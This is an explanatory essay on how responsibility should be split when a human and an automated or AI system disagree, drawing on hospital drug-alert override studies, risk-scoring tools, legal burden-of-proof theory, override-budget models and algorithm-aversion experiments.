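# Who should carry the burden of proof when a human and an AI disagree

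## What it means to put the burden of proof on the human or the AI

When a person and an automated system give different answers to the same question, some rule determines which answer people act on. A statute or hospital policy may state the rule, but often it is unwritten and exists only as a button that the software includes or omits. In law, the burden of proof is one side's duty to bring evidence or lose the dispute. Between a person and a machine, it is the broader duty to supply something extra (a reason, a second opinion, evidence) before one's answer replaces the default, which is the answer that stands if nobody does anything further. Hospitals, courts and police forces already use such rules. It is much less clear whether making the machine's answer harder to reject reduces their combined errors or mainly keeps people from correcting the machine's mistakes.

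Suppose a doctor at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan orders a statin, which lowers cholesterol, for a patient already on a fibrate, which lowers other blood fats. The two drugs together can damage muscle, so the software opens a window with the word "Contraindication!" and the reason for the warning. To keep the order, the doctor has to contact the hospital pharmacist for a password that changes every day, then enter it along with a reason. If the doctor just closes the window, the software cancels the order. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found that this pair set off more alerts than any other in a year of records. Doctors kept the order 35 times and dropped it 8 times.

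At an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, the default can be the opposite. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts its warnings into three grades. At the lowest grade, the doctor sees a notice, and the prescription goes out unless the doctor changes it. Someone must therefore act to stop the order, whereas in Hokkaido someone must act to keep it. Every design places the burden on somebody, because if no one acts, the patient either gets the drug or doesn't. At the middle grade, a doctor's reason for ignoring the warning goes to a pharmacist if one is online, and the prescription goes out if the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds. In 2024, time ran out on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions that reached a pharmacist, and the hospital issued 221 of them.

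### The ladder of friction

An override is any human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Designers can forbid overrides or allow them freely, but they usually add friction by requiring extra time, effort or permission, or by exposing the person to scrutiny. Designs can be roughly ranked by how much friction they add.

The lowest level is a passive notice, like Shanghai's lowest grade. At the next level, the user has to acknowledge the message. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, some record systems there asked prescribers to answer yes or no to whether they were complying, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. At the level above that, the user has to pick a reason from a list. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in chronic kidney disease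 that opened with an order already ticked. A doctor who did not want the order had to choose a justification, such as "will discuss with patient", or put the alert off to the next visit. The ticked box made the order the default, and the list added friction to declining it.

A written explanation takes more effort than a click, and colleagues, managers or a court may later read it, so people avoid writing one when they can. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, found that prescribers chose "other" from the list of reasons 98 times and typed an explanation 18 times.

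The next level up requires a colleague's permission, as with the Hokkaido password. Even this is a weaker barrier than it sounds. Nasuhara and colleagues counted 111 overrides in 170 alerts, and doctors nearly always selected "others" as the reason. The strictest level is an outright block. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* describes one at a Chinese county hospital, where doctors must modify contraindicated prescriptions and cannot appeal the block.

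Sources use the usual names for these steps inconsistently. A soft stop is an alert that the user can pass by acknowledging it or giving a reason. A hard stop is one that the user cannot pass, or can pass only with a third party's permission. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes the two in roughly this way. But the North Carolina study uses "hard-stop" for any alert that requires a response, which would include a yes-or-no box, so two hospitals that both report "hard stops" may have built quite different alerts.

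In the Shanghai records, doctors dropped or changed about 1% of the flagged prescriptions at the notice grade, 54% where they had to revise or document a reason, and 97% where they had to revise. These figures don't isolate the effect of friction, because the hospital put different problems into different grades, presumably the worse ones higher up. Tang and colleagues also report that only 3% of the 25,844 flagged prescriptions with a documented reason failed to go out, so giving a reason seems to have nearly always been enough to get a prescription through.

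### One-way rules, and friction on agreeing

Some rules let people depart from an automated result only toward caution. Police in Spain use VioGén, a questionnaire that scores the risk that a woman's abuser will hurt her again. Officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, though a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Under a strictly one-way rule, officers could raise the score but never lower it.

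Such a one-way rule can protect a woman whom the score wrongly places at low risk. This matters because about 85% of the women in more than 100,000 active cases were classified as low risk, and women with lower scores got less protection, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The rule cannot correct a score that is too high, so its remaining errors all send patrols or give shelter places to women who do not need them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how scarce patrols and shelter places are.

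Friction can also be added to getting the machine's answer. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that showed a language model's answer. For about half of the participants, the researchers required a second click in any subject where the person had beaten the model on a short quiz, and showed a message comparing the two scores. People looked at the model's answer less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had received the extra click, so the effect had spread to a subject where they may well have needed the help. The quiz had only five questions per subject, which is weak evidence of whether the person or the model is the better judge.

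In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue that a doctor who agrees with an AI owes a justification just as much as one who disagrees, because doctor and AI can reach the same conclusion through bad reasoning or by coincidence. Clinicians may also face liability for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, so *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that they record their reasons either way. Most real systems require a reason only when the clinician rejects the recommendation, which makes agreeing easier whether or not it is justified.

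### Joint error, and what an override rate leaves out

The measure for all these rules is the joint error rate, the share of final decisions that are wrong after both the human and the AI have contributed. It differs from measured accuracy, the share of cases the AI gets right when tested against known outcomes. A small invented example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge 1,000 scans. They agree on 900 and are both wrong on 40 of those. On the other 100, the AI is right 40 times, the doctor 50 times, and neither 10 times. The AI's measured accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on disagreements, the cases where the doctor would have decided otherwise, is 40%. If the doctor always accepts the AI's answer, 100 decisions are wrong. If the doctor never accepts it when they disagree, 90 are wrong. A doctor who always picked the better of the two answers would make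 50 wrong decisions, and one who always picked the worse would make 140.

Accepting the AI's wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting its right answer is under-reliance. Making overrides harder tends to reduce under-reliance but risks more over-reliance, so its effect on joint error depends on whether it prevents more mistakes than it adds. No override rule affects the 40 scans that the human and the AI both got wrong, because nobody sees a disagreement in those cases.

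Hospitals log overrides automatically, so override rates are easy to get, but a high rate can result from either careless doctors or useless alerts, and the rate alone doesn't show which. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Reviewers in those studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, and for drug-interaction alerts alone the range was 0% to 95%.

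Individual studies support both sides. In the primary-care study, reviewers called 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, many of them because the drugs together could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers initially accepted only 11.8% of alerts for very severe interactions, yet pharmacists checking the orders recommended a change in just 3.2%. One frequent alert in that study fired when a patient had prescriptions for two anticoagulants within 14 days, even if the patient never took them together, and doctors were right to override it in those cases.

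All of these verdicts rest on other clinicians' opinions, and few also consider what happened to the patients. Only 5 of the 23 reviewed studies looked at adverse drug events. In Hokkaido, the patients' records showed no incidents during up to 28 months of follow-up after the 111 overrides. That is mildly reassuring, but 111 overrides may be too few to reveal rare harms, and the records include only incidents that somebody noticed.

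A low override rate doesn't prove that the software is right, because a hard stop prevents almost all overrides whoever is right. The Shanghai hospital's main result, a rise in "rational" prescriptions from 95.2% to 96.8%, has a similar weakness, because a prescription counts as rational if it follows the software's own rules. The rise shows that doctors complied more often, but the joint error rate may or may not have fallen.

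### Four positions on who should carry the burden

The first position lets the human freely overrule the AI. European law leans this way. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that a human's mere presence does not satisfy this requirement. However, the Article's wording does not obviously rule out making overrides harder, for example by requiring a phone call and a password. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of respondents also favoured the human, saying that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm.

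On the second position, the AI's answer stands unless the human justifies departing from it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) traces a version of this position to the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner's epistemic duty is to align with a superior AI. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse a departure, but the doctor has to make that case.

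A third party can decide instead. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with the machine's should consult another physician. This puts the burden of proof on neither the doctor nor the machine, so neither wins by default. For this to work, the first doctor has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, and Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors will look first and fit their own diagnosis to the output.

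The last position assigns the burden by measured accuracy, so a system with a better record is harder to override. One proposal would show a doctor the AI's diagnosis only when the AI's confidence is well above that doctor's own success rate. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, object that this shifts the burden of proof heavily onto the physician, who would know that the system had the better score whenever it made a suggestion. The extra click in the language-model experiment applies the same principle in reverse by adding friction to the model's answer where the person is stronger.

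Real systems combine these positions. Shanghai's middle grade starts from the second position and brings in a pharmacist, as in the third. The doctor can then reject the pharmacist's refusal by documenting a reason, so the final decision is still the doctor's. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any one rule fits all cases and would first identify the kind of disagreement before choosing one.

### Alerts, risk scores and AI models

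Most of the long-run evidence comes from systems that few people would now call AI, and three kinds of system need keeping apart.

A rule-based alert fires when a written condition is met, so people can read the rule, see why it misfired and edit it. A single edit can also create thousands of disagreements between doctors and the system. Software in Shanghai had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for one children's nasal spray, but it flagged 3,022 in May 2024, after pharmacists revised the dosage rule in April. Such rules typically go wrong by being sound in general but irrelevant to the particular patient, as with the two anticoagulants, and a doctor who knows the patient can often spot this.

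A statistical risk score adds up weighted answers to give a level of risk. Examples include VioGén and the tools that some American judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant. It is hard to say that a score was wrong about one person, since some people at low risk will still be attacked and most people at high risk may not be, so accuracy has to be measured across a group. Outcome data are also incomplete, because a court learns whether a defendant would have offended on release only if a judge released him.

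A modern AI model learns patterns from data, so nobody can look up the rule behind a particular answer. Kempt and colleagues, writing about diagnostic systems in 2022, argue that this removes the normal way of settling a professional dispute, which is to exchange reasons until someone changes their mind. Language models now produce reasons on request, but a fluent reason doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The right answer is also harder to define when the output is a treatment plan. Pozzi and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends full-dose anticoagulation for a small lung clot while the doctor prefers to watch and wait, and the better course may be a short treatment that neither proposed.

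So the evidence partly carries over. How people respond to friction depends mostly on the people involved. Busy staff who click "others" to get past a drug alert will probably do the same to get past a model. But whether the staff or the system turns out to be right varies with both. A 90% override rate for a crude interaction alert can't be used to estimate how often doctors would be right to override a good image classifier, whose mistakes may fall on scans where the doctor has no extra information to correct it with.

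## When making overrides harder should reduce errors, in theory

Suppose a hospital starts requiring a phone call before a doctor can override its software. Some doctors will make the call and override anyway, so their patients get the same treatment a few minutes later. Others will give up and accept the software's answer, and any change in errors has to come from their decisions.

When the doctor and the software disagree in a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is right, so deterring a wrong override prevents an error and deterring a right one adds an error. If the phone call deters 20 overrides and 15 of those would have been wrong, the hospital avoids 15 errors and adds 5, for 10 fewer errors overall. So when both kinds of error are equally serious, friction lowers the joint error rate only if more than half of the overrides it deters would have been wrong.

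This is hard to check because a hospital's log shows the overrides that doctors made, but an abandoned override looks the same as ordinary agreement. The overrides that doctors abandon may also be quite different from the rest. Suppose doctors attempt 100 overrides and 60 are right. If the phone call deters 20 of them, 15 wrong and 5 right, it prevents 15 errors and causes 5, so there are 10 fewer errors even though most of the attempted overrides were right. The other 80 overrides each still require a call, or eight calls for every error avoided, which may or may not be worth it.

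When there are more than two possible answers, the doctor and the software can disagree and both be wrong. The test should then be whether the AI is right more often than the doctor, rather than whether more than half of the overrides are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 disputed scans, the doctor was right on 50 and the AI on only 40, so banning overrides would add 10 errors even though half of the overrides were wrong. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, similarly argues that the usual standard of proof in civil cases is a ratio of two probabilities rather than a fixed threshold of 0.5.

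### Overall accuracy and accuracy on disagreements

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a human is right in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the human is no more likely to err on a case that the AI gets wrong. They are both right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. In the other 260 they disagree, and the AI is right in 180 of those and the human in 80. Always using the human's answer would produce 200 errors and always using the AI's would produce 100, so a complete ban on overrides would halve the errors.

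The AI's 90% accuracy doesn't establish this by itself, because the AI that read the scans was just as accurate and the doctor there was right 91% of the time. Knowing both accuracies is enough to choose between forbidding every override and always letting the human's answer stand. Cases where the two agree add equally to both totals, so the gap in correct answers overall (900 against 800) always equals the gap in correct answers when they disagree (180 against 80). But most friction deters only some overrides, and a designer also has to decide where to put it. The designer can't decide that from the two overall accuracies, as splitting the same 1,000 cases shows.

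| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI accuracy | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Human accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreements | 207 | 53 | 260 |
| AI right, human wrong | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Human right, AI wrong | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Human's share of disagreements won | 17% | 83% | 31% |

The unfamiliar cases might be patients of a kind that was rare in the AI's training data. The totals are the same as before, so someone who saw only the last column wouldn't know about the split. Always following the human gives 80% accuracy, and always following the AI gives 90%. Following the AI in familiar cases and the human in unfamiliar ones gives 93.5%, or 65 errors instead of 100.

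To get that gain, somebody has to recognise unfamiliar cases before the outcome is known. Spotting only half of them would halve the gain. Wrongly handing a familiar case to the human does less harm than missing an unfamiliar one, but making that mistake in about 233 of the 900 familiar cases would cancel the whole gain.

Real data show a similar gap between an AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy when it disagrees with a human. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only about 62% of those where it disagreed with the human (out of every 100 cases, the AI alone was right in 21 and the human alone in 13).

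In practice, human and AI errors often overlap more than independence would imply, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose again that the AI is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and the human in 80%. If the human gets wrong every case that the AI gets wrong, they disagree in 100 cases and the human is never right. If their errors never coincide, they disagree in 300 cases and the human is right in 100. With the same accuracies, then, the share of overrides that are right can be anywhere from zero to a third.

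It is therefore better to make overrides easy where the human knows something the AI doesn't. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of choosing which parts of a long document a human should assess when an AI has already scored all of them. In their linear model, human input is most useful where human judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't track, provided that this variation also predicts the outcome. A large gap between human and AI scores doesn't by itself make human input useful. If an AI marks every paper two points too high but ranks papers as humans do, a reviewer can add little, since subtracting two points would fix the scores.

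They tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human scores on the three aspects their rule chose predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as human scores on all ten. Scores on the aspects where human and AI disagreed most were substantially worse predictors. But a language model derived the human scores from published reviews, so the method may work less well when reviewers answer the questions live.

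### Unequal costs and the legal burden of proof

In many settings one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Let L1 be the loss from a wrong override, L2 the loss from wrongly following the AI, and p the chance that the human is right. Overriding loses (1 − p) × L1 on average, and following the AI loses p × L2. Overriding is therefore the better choice when

p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

When both mistakes are equally bad, an override is worth allowing if it is more than 50% likely to be right, as before. But suppose the AI judges that a patient with chest pain can go home, and the doctor wants to keep her overnight. A wrong override wastes a hospital bed, while wrongly following the AI could mean a missed heart attack. If the second mistake is nine times as bad, the override only needs to be more than 10% likely to be right. So even overrides that are wrong 80% of the time would be worth allowing.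 A rule that deterred them would reduce errors but make patients worse off.

With that ratio, and a wrong override counted as one unit of loss, always following the AI in the 1,000 cases produces a loss of 720 units. Following it only in familiar cases produces a loss of 333, and always following the human produces a loss of 180. Always following the human is the least accurate policy, but it now has the smallest loss because even in familiar cases the human's 17% chance of being right is above the threshold.

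The threshold moves the other way if the AI recommends admitting the patient and the doctor wants to send her home. A wrong override could now be fatal, so the doctor should be at least 90% sure before overriding. The software should therefore make it easy to override toward caution and hard to override away from it. This gives some support to one-way rules, such as letting police raise a risk score but never lower it. But a strict ban on lowering the score goes further than the formula, which would allow it with strong enough evidence.

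Economists of law have studied much the same problem. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) examines why American civil courts generally find for whichever side is more likely than not to be right, and suspects that the 50% threshold appeals largely because it is an obvious number. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and the court's rule doesn't change how people behave, this threshold does minimise the total number of errors. This result matches the condition for deterred overrides and rests on the same assumptions.

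Kaplow argues that for decisions about what to allow in future, such as granting a licence or approving a drug, the standard should also depend on the harms and benefits. An examiner should want to be surer about someone who will drive hazardous loads than about an ordinary driver. He compares this to medicine, where nobody would choose surgery or chemotherapy just by asking whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. Overriding a diagnosis or a prescription is this kind of decision.

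A burden of proof can also be stated as a required strength of evidence. Kaplow (2013) shows in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that various legal standards can take this form. In the familiar cases, the AI is right more often when the two disagree, by 171 to 36. If wrongly overriding the AI is as bad as wrongly following it, the human should prevail only with further evidence that is at least 4.75 times as likely to turn up if the human is right as if the AI is right. In the unfamiliar cases, the human is right more often, by 44 to 9, so the AI's answer needs supporting evidence that favors it by a factor of nearly five. If wrongly following the AI is nine times as bad as wrongly overriding it, the human needs no further evidence even in the familiar cases.

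A better overall score also shouldn't automatically make the AI harder to override. Using the same figures, suppose an update raises its accuracy in familiar cases from 95% to 98%, which takes overall accuracy from 90% to 92.7%. The human is still right in 83% of the disagreements in unfamiliar cases, so a hospital that tightened the override rule everywhere would have no reason to tighten it for those cases.

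Most of Kaplow's article concerns how people adjust to the rule in advance, which the formula leaves out. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. The best standard depends on the people whose behaviour it would change, much as the effect of friction depends on the overrides it deters. A higher standard can increase the number of innocent people found liable, because weaker deterrence leads to more harm and so to more investigations, each of which may catch the wrong person. Override rules could backfire similarly. A doctor who expects to be overruled whenever she disagrees with the software has less reason to examine the patient closely enough to form her own view, and her accuracy might then fall below the 80% that justified giving her a say. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

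### Willingness to override and the ability to judge advice

People may wrongly override a machine because they are too ready to reject its advice, or because they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two causes.

Suppose each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap a lot. The person accepts whatever seems sound enough and rejects the rest. Ability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the person can't tell right advice from wrong. Willingness is where the person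 sets the cut-off for accepting advice. Berger and colleagues, who fit a model of this kind to their data, write the cut-off as c, which is positive for someone who leans toward rejecting advice and negative for someone who leans toward accepting it.

The table applies this to the 260 disagreements among the original 1,000 cases, assuming that impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. It also includes the 20 errors that the human and the AI share.

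| Errors per 1,000 cases | Leans toward rejecting (c = 1) | No leaning (c = 0) | Leans toward accepting (c = −1) | No overrides allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell right advice from wrong (d′ = 0) | 184 | 150 | 116 | 100 |
| Some ability (d′ = 1) | 150 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Good ability (d′ = 2) | 112 | 61 | 64 | 100 |

Friction moves a person to the right along a row. For someone who can't judge the advice at all, every step reduces errors, and a complete ban on overrides is best. Someone with some ability also benefits from a good deal of friction, but a ban raises errors from 87 back to 100. Someone with good ability and no leaning makes 61 errors, which is already close to the best possible, and a ban would add 39.

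The AI's superior accuracy therefore doesn't justify banning overrides by itself, since the AI is right 90% of the time in every row. How bad each kind of error is also matters. If wrongly following the AI is nine times as bad as wrongly overriding it, the losses in the middle row (leaving out the 20 shared errors) are 173, 278, 510 and 720 units from left to right, so any friction increases the loss.

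Moving down a column takes something other than friction, such as training or better information about each case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examines one source of such information, the AI's own confidence. It finds mathematically that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one, if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A prediction set, a short list of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, might also help by showing when the AI is unsure. Some friction may also improve judgement as a side effect. Having to write down a reason could prompt a doctor to look at the scan again, but it could equally prompt her to find a better justification for what she had already decided.

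### Who gives up when overriding gets harder

Friction can help only if people sometimes override when they shouldn't. Suppose a judge weighs the two errors as society would and accurately estimates her own chances of being right. If the errors are equally bad, she already overrules the algorithm only when she is more likely to be right than wrong. Most of the overrides that friction deters would therefore have been right, whichever ones they are, so friction adds errors.

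McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model what happens when such a judge also suffers a personal loss if she overrides the recommendation and is wrong, perhaps through an audit, public criticism or legal liability. Suppose that wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing someone each count as a loss of one unit, and that a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice loses two more units if he reoffends. Without the penalty, she releases anyone whose chance of reoffending is 50% or less. With it, she overrules a recommendation to jail only if the chance is 25% or less. If the algorithm recommends jail for a defendant she thinks is 30% likely to reoffend, she now jails him despite what she learned about him in the courtroom.

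As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm recommend jail less often, or make no recommendation when it is least certain, so that the judge has nothing to contradict. In the 1,000 cases, the software could give no answer for unfamiliar patients, if it could identify them.

The case for friction therefore rests on some fault in how people override. They may be overconfident or have no idea how good the AI is, or a doctor may reject the software's choice because it means more paperwork. Even then, it matters which people give up. Suppose doctors attempt 100 overrides, of which 50 are right. In 40 of them the doctor feels sure, and in 60 she has doubts. Friction deters 60 overrides, and three things could happen:

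- **Confidence tracks correctness.** The sure doctors are right 80% of the time and the doubtful ones 30%. If the doubtful ones give up, the hospital loses 18 right overrides and 42 wrong ones, and errors fall by 24.
- **The busy give up.** Doctors with no time to spare drop out, however sure they are. The hospital loses 30 right overrides and 30 wrong ones, and errors don't change.
- **The timid give up, and they were the better judges.** The doubtful doctors are right 70% of the time and the sure ones only 20%. Errors rise by 24.

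The hospital's log would look the same each time, with overrides falling from 100 to 40.

The type of friction probably affects which of these happens. Writing a reason is easier for a doctor who has a good one, so requiring it should mostly stop weak overrides, at least until doctors learn to click "other" instead. A phone call takes the same few minutes whether the doctor's case is strong or weak, so its effect depends more on how busy the ward is. Asking a senior colleague for permission is harder for a nervous junior doctor than for a confident one, even though nervousness is not good evidence that a doctor is wrong.

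### A limited budget of overrides

An organisation can also limit the number of overrides instead of making each one harder. The limit is sometimes unintended and comes from a shortage of hospital beds or a manager's patience. Someone with a limited number of overrides has to decide whether using one now is worth more than saving it for later. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out the best choice mathematically, using homelessness services as their example.

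In each period of the model, two households arrive and only one place is available. The default gives it to the household that is worse off. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can then override the default for an extra gain, Δ. If the default is the better choice, Δ is zero. The caseworker has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods.

The solution is a dynamic programme, which means working backwards from the last period. Write V(τ, k) for the total benefit that the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. Let μ be the average benefit from following the default for one period, and p the chance that the default is already the better choice. Then

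V(τ, k) = μ + p × V(τ − 1, k) + (1 − p) × E[max{V(τ − 1, k), Δ + V(τ − 1, k − 1)}],

where E stands for the average over the possible gains. Inside the brackets, the caseworker compares keeping the override with taking the gain and having one fewer for the future. The best policy is to override only when Δ is at least V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), which is the value of having that override available later. This threshold falls as time runs out, and it is lower for someone with more overrides left.

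In the simplest version, the caseworker has two days and one override. On the second day there is nothing left to save it for, so the caseworker uses it for any gain. Saving the override is therefore worth the average gain on the second day, counting days with no gain as zero. That average is the threshold a gain must exceed for the caseworker to use the override on the first day.

Suppose the gain from an override is 10 on half of all days and zero on the rest, for an average of 5. The caseworker should take a gain of 10 on the first day, because waiting is worth only 5. Now suppose the average is still 5, but the gain is zero on half of all days, 2 on 45% and 82 on 5%. The caseworker should then pass up a gain of 2 and wait for a possible 82. This yields 8.85 on average, against 7.5 for using the override at the first opportunity. When most gains are small and a few are enormous, a caseworker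 who uses the override early risks missing an enormous gain later.

For a broad class of distributions, Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains doesn't affect how often the best policy uses an override. Multiplying every gain by 100 also multiplies the threshold by 100, so how often overrides are used depends only on the shape of the distribution. In the two-day version with exponentially distributed household benefits, the caseworker uses the override on the first day 30% of the time. In one simulation with extremely uneven benefits, the figure was below 1%.

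In the model, caseworkers know the exact gain from each override and never override by mistake. The model therefore covers how to ration good overrides but leaves out the bad ones that friction is supposed to stop. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the rule could keep the same form if caseworkers had only a rough idea of the gain, with the threshold applying to their best estimate. A hard limit is also dangerous because once caseworkers have used all their overrides, the default stands however much harm it does. This danger is greatest where rare cases matter most, such as in intensive care.

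The paper compares the model with St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to override the usual pattern by sending a household to a shelter instead of transitional housing. The odds of such an override were 19% lower when departures were one standard deviation, or 4.4, higher. Overrides in the other direction became somewhat more common, but that result is weak enough to be chance. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

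This fits the idea that people override more freely when they give up less by doing so. It would also fit simpler accounts in which caseworkers respond to shortages without saving anything for later. The Monday peak could come from weekend staffing, or from households that waited over the weekend and arrived in worse shape.

There was also no algorithm to override in those years, nor any written rule for placing households. Pokharel and colleagues inferred the usual pattern with a short decision tree based on 34 facts about each household, and counted the about 21% of placements that departed from the tree as overrides. A more complex model predicted placements much better, so some of these "overrides" may have been routine decisions that the short tree was too simple to predict. The records also don't show the gain from each override, so we can't tell from them whether caseworkers saved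 their overrides for the households that would benefit most, or whether a tighter limit would have left those households better or worse off.

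## Laboratory experiments on why people reject algorithms

Friction can only help if people reject good advice too often. To test whether they do, psychologists have paid participants for accurate forecasts. The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title is now the usual name for preferring human judgement to a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

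In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university lab acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read the applications of real past students and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's percentile from the same information.

Most participants began with 15 unpaid practice cases. Some saw the model's forecast and then the student's true result, some made their own forecast and then saw the result, and some did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose either the model's forecasts or their own to count for all of the next 10 students, and earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

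People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better choice. In the paid round, the model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of practice results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Even those who had seen it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen its results, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

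The model had a much bigger lead in a second task, in which participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. In the larger of two experiments, participants missed by 8.3 ranks on average, compared with 4.3 for the model. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. Even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a state exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

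People with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place about 17, but the true figures were 6 and 2. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human. In effect, they put the burden of proof on the algorithm, which had to seem better before they would use it.

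But these participants chose a forecaster in advance, which is more like a hospital deciding whether to install software than a doctor overriding one alert.

### A small freedom to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, in print 2018), Dietvorst and colleagues gave some participants more options than accepting or rejecting a model's forecasts outright. Participants predicted how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test, again as percentiles and with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could either use its forecasts unchanged or work without them. Others could choose the model and still adjust each forecast by a limited amount, or replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. An earlier draft of the paper also reports the same comparison for the airline task. The table shows the share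 of people who chose the model.

| Task | No changes allowed | Each forecast adjustable, up to a limit | Any 10 of 20 forecasts replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a lab | 32% | 76% (limit of 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 71% (limit of 10), 71% (5), 68% (2) | not tested |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (limit of 5 ranks) | 77% |

Cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to acceptance. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to fix a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the answer more than the power to correct it. With limits of 10, 5 and 2, those who accepted the model moved its forecasts by only 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles on average. The effect also appeared with human forecasts. When the forecasts came from another participant, letting people adjust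 them by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance from 21% to 41%.

In both test-score experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them used it. This seems to count against banning overrides, at least when people can refuse the model. In a further experiment, 818 online participants had to use the model for their first 10 forecasts. Some had to use it unchanged, some could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust it freely. Those who had to use it unchanged did about as well as those who could make limited adjustments, and significantly better than those who could adjust it freely.

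In the second round, people chose their own method. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts within the limit missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely, and 24.5 for those who forecast without the model. Some of these differences may come from differences between the people who chose each method. But people were randomly offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

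Combining these errors with the shares from the online test-score experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off:

- If nobody can change the model, 47% accept it and the rest work alone, for an average error of about 21.5 percentiles.
- If people can adjust it slightly, about 70% accept it, for an average error of about 19.9.
- If everyone has to use it unchanged, the average error is 18.2.

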